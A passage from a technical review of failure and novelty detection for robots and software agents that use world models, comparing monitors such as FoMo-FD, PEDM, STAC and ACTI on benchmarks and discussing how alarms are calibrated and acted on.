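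The camera's position mattered a great deal. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. It caught all 40 failures in the tissue task but only 33 of 120 in the ring task, and 20 of those 33 were runs with blood on the image. Huang and colleagues point out that signs of failure often appear near the instrument's tip, where the wrist camera has a better view. Raising an alarm when either camera's score was too high caught 96.2% of failures, only slightly more than the wrist camera caught alone.

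The table compares scores on the same 400 runs. The first four rows use the same type of flow-matching world model, although the version without commands was trained separately. The last three use other methods.

| Score | Wrist: detected | Wrist: false alarms | Fixed: detected | Fixed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD's distance in noise space | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% | 46.9% | 2.5% |
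| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Predictive spread | 4.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% | 20.3% | 12.5% |

FoMo-FD had a clear lead with the wrist camera, but logpZO caught slightly more failures with the fixed one. The commands helped most clearly in the runs with a frozen wrist camera, where the full monitor caught 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the version without commands and 1 for logpZO. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple dedicated check could catch a frozen camera just as well.

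The headline figures come from one training run that did slightly better than average. Across four seeds, the wrist camera's detection rate averaged 93.4% and its false-alarm rate 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points for false alarms. The detection rate is therefore fairly reliable, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain.

### A conflicting result on the cable robot

Predictive spread was almost useless on the surgical robot, although Ward and colleagues had found that it reliably warned of failure on their two-armed robot. They tested it on nine failed runs, most of which involved dropped cables, and 14 successful ones. They randomly split the successful runs in half 32 times, each time using one half to set a threshold with a 15% false-alarm target and the other half to test it, and averaged the results.

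| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive spread | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| logpZO | 91.3% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 45.8% | 19.4% |
| Random numbers | 25.7% | 44.7% |

With nine failures, each one changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points, so the top three scores differ by less than one run. Even nine detections out of nine would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%. The last row is also a reason for caution, because random scores should have produced a false alarm rate near the 15% target. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatches between target and result to the small number of successful runs.

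The small sample doesn't explain the conflict with the surgical test, though, because a monitor that catches 4% of failures would almost never catch eight out of nine. The failed cable runs also probably didn't score higher just because they lasted longer. Longer runs give even a random score more chances to peak, but the random score flagged failures less often than successes.

A more likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Ward and colleagues' network outputs a standard deviation σ for each number in the next latent. Huang and colleagues' flow model has no such output, so they adapted the score by drawing 16 samples of the future latent and measuring their spread.

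These two quantities may respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. One term in Ward and colleagues' training loss, as printed, is

−E[log N(z; μ, σ²)] = log σ + ½ log(2πe),

where z is a random draw from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The state that actually came next does not appear, so this term rewards a small σ on every training input, even when the prediction is wrong. If the team's code matches the formula, training pushed σ down on normal inputs and left it free to be larger elsewhere, which would make it a useful novelty score. The spread of samples from a flow model instead reflects how varied the next states were in the training data, and an unfamiliar input can still produce 16 similar samples. However, the paper describes the term as making the true states likely, so the formula may be a misprint.

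Other differences could also have contributed:

- Ward and colleagues smoothed their scores over 50 time steps.
- Their model received 52 measurements of the robot's own body as well as images.
- A person steered their robot, while a trained policy controlled the surgical one.
- They counted an alarm at any point in a failed run as a detection. In one of their examples, the uncertainty rose before the cable fell. A score that rose early and then dropped back would get no credit under the surgical team's rule.

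The choice of threshold explains little of the low detection rate. Even when Huang and colleagues chose each task's threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms, predictive spread caught only 6.9% of failures with the wrist camera.

Prediction error also did much worse on the surgical robot, scoring 19.7% compared with 87.5%. Huang and colleagues made their single forecast by starting the flow from zero noise. When several outcomes are normal, this can have the same weakness as a mean forecast, so prediction error might have scored higher with a better forecast.

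The surgical test is strong evidence against using the spread of flow samples as an alarm, but it doesn't refute the result for a σ that the network outputs directly. Settling the question would require running both scores on the same recordings. Until then, a team that wants to use predictive spread should test it on its own model and robot.

### Accuracy and timing on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with about 2,000 runs each, and two real-robot tasks, with about 50 runs each. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, which a team wouldn't know in advance. Very different monitors can also have the same balanced accuracy. For example, 76% could mean detecting 57% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate, or 92% of failures with a 40% false alarm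 rate.

FIPER, Römer and colleagues' monitor, had an average balanced accuracy of 78% over five tasks and five seeds. Its accuracy varied more by task than by seed, and was 66% for sorting blocks and 96% for pushing a chair. In the same test, logpZO averaged 69% and STAC, which checks whether successive action plans agree, averaged 68%. The team chose the settings for each method that worked best across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably a little high.

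STAC comes from Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes. Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues used data from the Sentinel study for this task and got 71%. One difference is that Sentinel adds up the score from the start of the run. Failed runs often last until time runs out, so their totals keep growing after a successful run would have ended. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer than successful ones, but that it delayed the alarm.

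Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations, where STAC's alarms came later, on average, than successful runs finished. An alarm that late may add little to a simple timer that warns when a task is taking too long.

Römer and colleagues propose *timestep-wise accuracy*, a version of balanced accuracy in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm sounds. An alarm 30% of the way through the time limit counts as 0.7 of a detection. FIPER scored 0.65, modestly better than the 0.50 that a monitor would score by flagging every run at the first step. The measure is flawed because it counts time from the start of the run, so an alarm that sounds before anything has gone wrong gets more credit than one that sounds just as the robot drops the object.

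In simulated tests made up mainly of failures in which the policy consistently did the wrong thing, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair into place, with 10 failed and 10 successful runs. STAC caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two combined caught all ten, with one false alarm. Huang and colleagues' vision-language model did far worse on the surgical robot, where it caught fewer than a fifth of failures with the wrist camera. They used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and gave it one frame per second, while Agia used GPT-4o. A chair in the wrong place is also much easier to see than a needle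 slipping in a gripper.

### Recognising known failures

The tests so far don't distinguish between kinds of failure, but an operator may want to know which kind has occurred. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) trained two world models for a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites, one on videos of successful readings and the other on videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Their method classifies a video as a success if it fits only the success model, as a known failure if it fits only the failure model, and as unfamiliar if it fits neither.

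The test used 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 unfamiliar videos with problems such as glare, shadows and blur. With each threshold set at the 90% level of its calibration scores, the detector used prediction error to classify about 91% of each group correctly. At the 95% level, accuracy fell to 76% for successes and 77% for unfamiliar videos. At the 100% level, the detector classified only 9% of successes and none of the other videos correctly.

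A more tolerant threshold makes successes harder to recognise because a video counts as a success only if the failure model also classifies it as abnormal. When both thresholds are high, both models accept nearly every video, and the rule has no category for a video that both accept. Ho and colleagues preferred the 90% level after comparing results on the test videos, so the 91% result at that level is probably somewhat optimistic.

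They also compared the system's timing with a human observer's, using the 95% level. With prediction error, the system decided about 2 to 3.5 seconds earlier than the observer, on videos that averaged 10 seconds. With another score, based on the distance from typical latents, it decided six to nine seconds earlier, often almost as soon as the video began. Ho and colleagues suspect that this score had overfitted to the calibration videos. An early decision may therefore reflect some incidental feature of the scene rather than an early sign of trouble. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays, so the system lost any advantage of a few seconds.

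### What failure data add

The detector in *Foresight* learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. It turns a world model's predictions into a failure score using a transformer, a network that can take the whole run so far into account. The team compared it with detectors trained only on successes and with SAFE, which also learns from labelled failures but uses the policy's internal representations. Successful runs in the three simulated benchmarks average 253, 1,484 and 8,557 steps. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the balanced accuracy.

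| Detector | Learns from failures | LIBERO-Long | ManiSkill-Long | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Random network distillation | No | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Gauge-inspection method, success model only | No | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| SAFE, without memory | Yes | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
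| SAFE, with memory | Yes | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| Foresight, without memory | Yes | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.56 |
| Foresight, transformer | Yes | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.78 |

On the shortest tasks, learning from failures barely changed the AUROC, although it improved the calibrated alarm. The gain was largest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long household tasks such as cooking hot dogs. The best detector trained only on successes had an AUROC of 0.65 there, compared with 0.76 for the transformer. Successful runs probably vary so much over thousands of steps that unusual behaviour is a poor sign of failure, and labelled examples help a detector learn which differences matter.

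SAFE without memory had the same labels but performed close to chance on all three benchmarks, so the labels alone weren't enough. Some of the transformer's advantage therefore comes from its memory and some from the world model, but the comparison doesn't separate these effects from that of the failure data.

On real robots, the transformer had the highest AUROC for three of the four policies tested. The largest gain was for π0.5, where it scored 0.87 and random network distillation scored 0.78. For the remaining policy, SmolVLA, random network distillation was slightly better, at 0.82 compared with 0.79.

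These tests also favoured learning from failures. The BEHAVIOR-1K data contained 100 runs of each task, half of them failures, which left about 100 failures for training in each round. A delivery robot that seldom fails would take far longer to produce that many. The test failures also came from the same tasks and policies as the training failures, so the main results don't show how well the detector would recognise a new kind of failure.

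### How many alarms are real

In the surgical test, 306 of the 308 wrist-camera alarms that counted towards the two rates were real. That figure depends on the test's unusual mix of runs, four out of five of which were failures. If a robot with the same monitor failed on one run in 100, it would have 100 failures in 10,000 runs, and the monitor would catch about 96 of them. The monitor would also raise false alarms on 2.5% of the 9,900 successes, or about 248 runs. Only 96 of the 344 alarms, or 28%, would be real.

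| Share of runs that fail | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

The surgical policies failed on about a quarter of their ordinary runs, so most alarms would signal real failures. As a policy improves, a growing share of its alarms will be false, even if the monitor doesn't change.

The 28% is uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms in 80 runs. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.7%, which would make 58% of alarms real, to 8.7%, which would make 10% real. With the average rates from the four seeds, 17% of alarms would be real.

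False alarms also interrupt people more often when a robot completes more runs per hour. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, a robot that completes 40 runs an hour would needlessly interrupt its supervisor about once an hour.

If one run in 100 fails, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1% for at least half the alarms to be real. Calibrating the detector for a 1% rate takes 99 successful runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take another 299 successful runs without a false alarm, nearly four times as many successes as in the surgical test.

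## When unfamiliar does not mean incompetent, and the reverse

A situation can be familiar or unfamiliar, and a robot can succeed or fail in it. For a delivery robot, the four combinations might be:

| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | It delivers along a dry pavement, as usual | It gets stuck on a steep ramp that it has never climbed reliably |
| **Unfamiliar** | It crosses a lobby with new wallpaper | It slides on ice for the first time |

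A novelty alarm correctly stays silent on the dry pavement and correctly sounds on the ice. In the lobby it may well give a false alarm, and on the ramp it may miss the failure.

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a simulated robot arm coped with unfamiliar conditions. The arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target. The team changed the task in five ways and ran the same policy 100 times in each version. A dangerous drop is a fall to the floor, or a fall of more than 10 centimetres onto the table. The last column gives the range of AUROCs for three detectors at distinguishing time steps in the changed version from normal ones.

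| Condition | Successes in 100 runs | Runs with a dangerous drop | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box close to the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 0.76–0.78 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Box sliding sideways | 44 | 68 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 0.99 |

Success in unfamiliar conditions ranged from 14% to 89%. Encouragingly, the three changes that lowered it most were also the easiest to detect. The heavy box is more worrying because it caused 30 dangerous drops and was hard to detect. Only 18 of the heavy-box runs failed, so at least 12 successful runs included a dangerous drop. Whether the arm is competent with a heavy box therefore depends on whether the stated outcome rules out drops.

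### Harmless novelty

New wallpaper can raise a camera-based monitor's novelty score because the score depends on the whole image. The policy may steer by the distance to the walls and ignore their colour, but an ordinary novelty score doesn't account for which features the policy uses.

A policy can also succeed by correcting for a change. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced PEDM, a detector that uses five networks. Each network predicts a distribution over the next state from the current state and action. PEDM draws 200 samples from each network, and its score is the smallest squared error among all 1,000 samples. The team disturbed four simulated robots by changing their mass, pushing them or altering their actions.

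In CartPole, severe disturbances lowered the reward by only 2% because the policy corrected for them, yet PEDM detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, severe disturbances lowered the reward by 15%, and the AUROC was 0.93. PEDM could barely detect disturbances of about 1%, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.58, but these hardly affected the reward.

PEDM was also one of the three detectors in the box-moving tests, where Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in normal operation. They counted an alarm as a detection only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a dangerous drop. On average, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of the preventable drops, but they also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the runs where no alarm was needed. Some of these false alarms probably came from setting the threshold on single time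 steps instead of whole runs. The results also varied widely with the type of change. PEDM caught 98% of the preventable drops with the large box but only 43% with the heavy one.

### Failure in familiar conditions

If engineers train the monitor on all of the robot's trips, it learns to treat the robot's struggles on the steep ramp as normal. Leaving out the failed trips helps only partly, because a trip that ends with the robot stuck may look like a successful one until the wheels start to slip.

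A forecast is better suited to this kind of failure than an alarm. If the world model was trained on both failed and successful climbs, many of its simulated trips up the ramp should fail.

A wrong goal can also lead to behaviour that looks normal. If someone enters flat 21 instead of flat 12, the robot drives smoothly, waits at the crossings and leaves the parcel at the wrong door. The world model can predict every step accurately, because it predicts the effects of actions and has no record of what the customer wanted. The misaligned rings and shunts that FoMo-FD often missed are similar. To detect such failures, the monitor must check the outcome, for example by comparing the final position with the address on the order.

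Haider and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that detecting unfamiliar situations gives no guarantee about an agent's performance in familiar ones.

### Why a monitor can miss something new

The likelihood paradox is one reason unfamiliar situations can get normal scores. Another is that the model generalises too well, as when an autoencoder trained on clear pavements accurately rebuilds a picture of a fallen tree.

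A world model can generalise too well when a state is new but changes in the usual way. A box near the table's edge is in an unusual place, but it moves like any other box. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest training examples identified this change with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for PEDM. For the heavy box, which moved differently, PEDM was slightly better (0.78 against 0.76).

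Several networks can also generalise in the same wrong way. When the 2023 team used the variance of PEDM's predictions, instead of their error, as the score, the AUROC for severe disturbances fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on CartPole and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher, a simulated arm. The team suspects the networks often made similar, overconfident errors.

Slow drift can go undetected because each new prediction starts from readings that have already drifted. Suppose a delivery robot's position sensor drifts by 1 millimetre per step, and one-step prediction errors are normally about 10 millimetres. If the world model predicts from the latest reading, the drift adds only 1 millimetre to each error, even after 1,000 steps, when the reading is wrong by a metre. A drift of δ per step adds hδ to the error of a prediction made h steps ahead. Predicting 50 steps ahead would raise the effect to 50 millimetres,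 but ordinary errors also grow over longer predictions, and the monitor has to wait 50 steps to compare each prediction with the result.

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) reports this pattern in an early benchmark with seven simulated environments. In each environment, they recorded 10,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs for each of eight changes, which began at a random moment. Four changes affected the sensors (noise, shutdown, wrong calibration and drift), and four affected the dynamics (wind from the left or right, altered gravity, and altered parts of the agent). Their main detector, the ensemble RIQN, predicts future observations. With one-step predictions, drift was much harder to detect than the other sensor faults. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made drift easier to detect but sensor shutdown harder.

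Across Danesh and Fern's four prediction methods, the AUROC averaged 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the environment, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Changed dynamics were harder to detect, although they tended to harm performance more. False alarms also sounded at 9% to 18% of normal time steps, which Danesh and Fern considered too often for practical use.

PEDM was also weak at detecting drift, with an AUROC of 0.57 on CartPole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. It isn't clear how much harm the missed drift did. Danesh and Fern reported that drift reduced HalfCheetah's average reward from 2,821 to 2,002. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results and measured a fall from 2,824 to only 2,807.

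Noise can also change its pattern without becoming any larger. Ordinary sensor noise varies randomly from one frame to the next, while dust on a camera lens causes a similar error in every frame. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in its simplest form by giving detectors a constant signal with noise added. At first, each noise value was independent of the others. Later, the noise followed

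Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where φ might be 0.95, so that each value stayed close to the previous one. The overall size of the noise didn't change.

Independent noise is unpredictable, so the best prediction is always its average. The prediction error is then the noise itself, which is as large after the change as before. Consistent with this, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51. The team's own detector, DEXTER, which calculates many statistics over the last ten observations, including the correlation between successive values, reached 0.89. But DEXTER was much worse at detecting severe disturbances of CartPole, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.71, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 for PEDM. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two approaches.

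A change may also affect something the monitor doesn't observe. If a parcel falls out of a delivery robot that has no sensor in its cargo compartment, every reading may stay within its usual range. But a hidden fault sometimes has visible side effects. If an engine sticks, a log of commands won't contain the fault, but the vehicle's motion may reveal it.

### Newer benchmarks

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with 20 altered runs for each kind. For seven of the changes, the table gives the highest AUROC any detector reached and the average delay before that detector raised an alarm. Each altered run had 334 steps left when the change began, so a delay of 334 means that the alarm never sounded.

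| Change | Best AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| All movements exaggerated | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Engine stuck on one action | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each was a genuine reading a few steps earlier. PEDM had the best AUROC for the gradual change, but its alarm usually came just before the end of the run or not at all. Its threshold was the highest score in normal data held back from training, and the altered runs seldom exceeded it until late.

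The benchmark also corrects a bias in earlier tests. Novelty scores often rise or fall during a normal run, so comparing scores before and after a change can count this trend as detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each score in an altered run with the score at the same time step in an unaltered one. For one detector, this reduced the average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

The three older benchmarks compared time steps within the same runs, so their figures may be biased too. The bias can also lower a detector's score. In the 2023 tests with minor disturbances, some simple detectors had AUROCs as low as 0.23 because the robots' opening movements looked more unusual than anything that happened after the disturbance.

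In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors, six environments and ten policies per environment. They found that eight of the detectors would appear to detect a change in completely normal runs if a test compared later steps with earlier ones.

Their new detector, ACTI, had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It uses two models, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards to the previous state. Its score measures how far the difference between the models' log-likelihoods departs from its usual value at that time step, averaged over the last 20 steps. A version without the backward model did about as well and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so the team recommends that version. Averaging mattered more. For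 changes of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added four steps to the detection delay.

The 0.958 covers only four kinds of change: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings, and a stuck actuator. The team excluded a change from the main comparison if it failed their checks in any environment, for example because its effect didn't grow steadily with its severity. This removed the kinds of change that had been hardest to detect. ACTI's AUROC for delayed readings was only about 0.68, about the same as PEDM's in the earlier benchmark.

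Simple methods can also do well. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used just two statistics, a run's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that this matched or beat more complex detectors with about one six-hundredth of the computation.

These benchmarks reward a detector for noticing a change, even if the agent can cope with it. The earlier *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) instead tested whether an alarm could anticipate failures in a driving simulator. It introduced SelfOracle, which tracks an autoencoder's reconstruction error over time. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle anticipated 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. Its false-alarm rate was 1% in normal driving conditions, but that figure doesn't cover harmless novelty, such as rain that the car handles well, where a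 reconstruction score seems most likely to cause false alarms.

### When prediction errors matter

When an agent uses its world model to choose actions as well as to detect novelty, the size of a prediction error can be a poor guide to whether the agent will choose well. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a choice between two actions, and that the largest possible error can leave every choice unchanged.

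Suppose a delivery robot has a 70.1% chance of arriving on time by the canal and a 70.0% chance by the high street. If its world model underestimates the canal route by 0.2 percentage points, the robot will choose the high street. Now suppose the model predicts everything correctly except the colour of passing cars, which it always gets wrong. Its predicted scenes never match the real ones, so its error is the maximum possible under a standard measure called total variation distance. But the colours don't affect the delivery, so the robot makes the same choices as with a perfect model.

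Choosing the high street costs the robot only 0.1 percentage points, but small errors can add up over a long task. Consider a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and R at each step. If the predicted probabilities at each step are wrong by at most ε in total variation distance, and the rewards are known, the bound of Zhu and colleagues implies that the predicted total reward is wrong by at most

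½H(H − 1)Rε.

For 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1 per step and an error of 0.001, this is 4.95 out of a possible 100. A comparison between two policies could be wrong by twice that, or 9.9.

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose accepting a plan only if its predicted advantage over a reference plan exceeds a bound on the relevant errors. If a promising plan doesn't meet this condition, the agent should test the world model further. They tried the rule on three benchmarks in which language models call software tools. The small model Llama-3.1-8B completed 63% of tasks on average without a world model, 51% when it always relied on one, and 92% with the rule.

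When a plan goes badly, the world model or the policy that uses it may be at fault. *Dual-Frontier* proves that passively watching the agent can't always show which, however many runs someone records. The proof uses two-step worlds. In a simple example, a robot first turns left or right. If it turns right, it then takes either the main road or a lane, but its planner never considers the lane. The table gives the points each route earns in two possible worlds.

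| Route | World model's prediction | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Right, then main road | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Right, then lane | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The robot always turns left and earns 20 points, 80 fewer than it could. In world A, the world model is at fault, because with an accurate one the robot would take the main road. In world B, the planner is at fault, because even with an accurate world model it would ignore the lane and turn left. The robot makes identical trips in both worlds, so recordings of a thousand trips would not distinguish them. The predictions for the left turn are also exactly right, so a score based on prediction error would stay low in both worlds.

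Both faults can also contribute to the loss. If the main road in world B earned 60 points instead of 10, an accurate world model would recover 40 of the missing 80 points, and recovering the other 40 would require a better planner.

One trip along the main road would distinguish world A from world B. An engineer who wants to know what to fix may therefore learn more from a deliberate test than from a longer log. The proof covers the worst case, and logs from a policy that sometimes tries other routes would be more informative.

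### Language-model software agents

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested a monitor based on a simple model of normal behaviour on programs written by language-model agents. The programs played two arcade games and a survival game, managed a simulated online service, or compiled reports in AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps. From 20 normal runs per program, the monitor learned the usual ranges of various statistics, and a minimum number of successes where the program could observe them. The team then changed each program's environment and counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original performance. The monitor missed 5% and 18% of failures in the arcade games and none in the online service. In AppWorld it missed 61%, because the changes affected data formats and other details that it didn't record. The monitor is much simpler than a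 deep generative model, and it watched the finished programs rather than the language models' own decisions.

In the arcade games and the online service, the monitor raised unnecessary alarms in 52% to 69% of the changed cases where the program still worked. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, raised unnecessary alarms in at most 11% of these cases and missed 7% to 9% of failures. When an agent can observe its own results, checking them directly therefore seems more useful than measuring novelty. AppWorld programs can't observe whether their reports are correct, but their checks can still be improved. The checks that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote under standard instructions missed 95% of failures in one set of AppWorld programs. When the team told Codex that only these checks could call it back to make repairs, it wrote new programs whose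 checks missed no failures.

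## Acting on an alarm

When a delivery robot's alarm sounds, the simplest response is to stop. Stopping on a pavement usually delays the delivery by a few minutes, but stopping on a road could cause a collision, and a drone that stops its motors will fall. Even where stopping is safe, someone has to decide what the robot should do next. Researchers have tested four other responses: making a new forecast, handing control to a person, steering away from unfamiliar situations, and retraining the policy.

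### Making a new forecast

A forecast made at the depot goes out of date when conditions change, but repeating it at every step would take too much computation. Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), developed by Conlon and colleagues, makes a new forecast only after a surprising observation:

1. Before the task, simulate a set of runs and save the predicted distribution of each monitored variable at each time step.
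2. Calculate the GOA score, which rates how well the simulated runs meet the required standard, and report it.
3. At each step of the real run, compare each monitored variable with its saved prediction, using the surprise index, which is low for improbable observations.
4. If the lowest index is above a threshold δ, carry on.
5. Otherwise, simulate the rest of the task from the present state, replace the saved predictions and report the new score.

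Replacing the predictions stops one delay from causing repeated alarms. A delivery robot that waits two minutes at a gate would otherwise stay behind its predictions for the rest of the trip.

In the 2023 delivery simulation, the vehicle tracked the number of craters and dust zones it could see within 10 squares on a 50-by-50 grid. If the surprise index fell below 0.05, it recalculated the score for all three destinations and headed for the best one. Conlon and colleagues ran 100 deliveries for each method with fixed obstacles and 100 with obstacles that moved at step 10 without the vehicle's knowledge. With fixed obstacles, ET-GOA did no better than a single forecast at the start, as expected. When the obstacles moved, it made significantly more deliveries than either a single forecast or a random choice of destination. In a separate test, recalculating after a surprise lowered the score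 when obstacles had appeared and raised it when they had vanished.

In 2024, Conlon and colleagues tested the trigger on a wheeled robot in simulation and in a laboratory. Every second, they calculated a model-quality score, the lowest surprise index among the robot's three position coordinates. As the unexpected disturbance, they used a patch of ground that slowed and jolted the robot in simulation, and sandbags in the laboratory. The table gives the average score over 20 runs.

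| Condition | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected disturbance | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The score clearly separated the three conditions, but the values for the accurate model are suspiciously high. A single surprise index should average 0.5, and the lowest of three should average no more than that, so the world model probably overestimated its uncertainty. In a related test of thresholds, the team set a minimum of 1 metre for the predicted standard deviation, so the robot had to be almost 2 metres from its expected position before the index fell below 0.05.

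Each check took an average of 0.003 seconds, while each new forecast took 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. Raising the threshold produced more forecasts and more accurate ones, with accuracy measured as agreement with forecasts made at every step using the same world model. The test therefore measured how much ET-GOA loses by forecasting less often, but not whether its forecasts matched the robot's real chance of reaching its goal.

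Neither world model was learned from data. The 2023 model was a copy of the simulated environment, and the 2024 model was Webots, an engineering simulator. A small learned model would probably run faster, but it would make errors in unfamiliar conditions, and these tests do not cover such errors. The robot could add new obstacles to its simulator because the team had attached tags to them that its camera could identify. Updating the model would be harder outside a laboratory. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, 2025) reports that GOA scores also reflected changes in a learning-based aircraft's ability to achieve its mission.

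### Handing over to a person

A new forecast can help a person decide when to take control. In ten demonstrations in 2024, the team put a cardboard box in front of the physical robot, which couldn't drive round it unaided. The alarm triggered a new forecast of "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor used a games controller to steer the robot round the box and then handed control back, and the next forecast was "very good confidence". The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not whether an ordinary operator would benefit from it.

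*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested ordinary users, but with forecasts made before the task rather than alarms during it. The study recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abandon the task. They lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. In some tasks the screen showed one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants this level came from 100 simulated runs, and for others it was random.

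Participants failed significantly less often with genuine forecasts than with none. They also gave up more often, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successes. Their trust in the robot rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The robot's driving affected trust much more than the forecasts did. Participants trusted the robot far more when it followed its policy than when it chose half its moves at random.

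Conlon and colleagues found that participants took more control when the reported confidence was low, and that they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. An overconfident forecast could therefore lead someone to leave a failing robot in charge.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports better performance and increased trust in a similar online study. This is probably the same experiment as the 155-participant study summarized in *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, because the findings match. The two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

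The doughnut-truck experiment also found better performance and slightly higher trust. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small rise in trust appropriate for such a difficult task, and say that later studies, including one with physical hardware, had similar results. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study closer to real alarm use, in which 21 people did other tasks while working with a live robot that updated its forecasts. The description gives no results.

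Experience with other alarms suggests that people may respond less to a robot's alarms if too many are false. Researchers call responding to an alarm *compliance* and distinguish it from *reliance*, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. Reliance is dangerous if the monitor misses failures.

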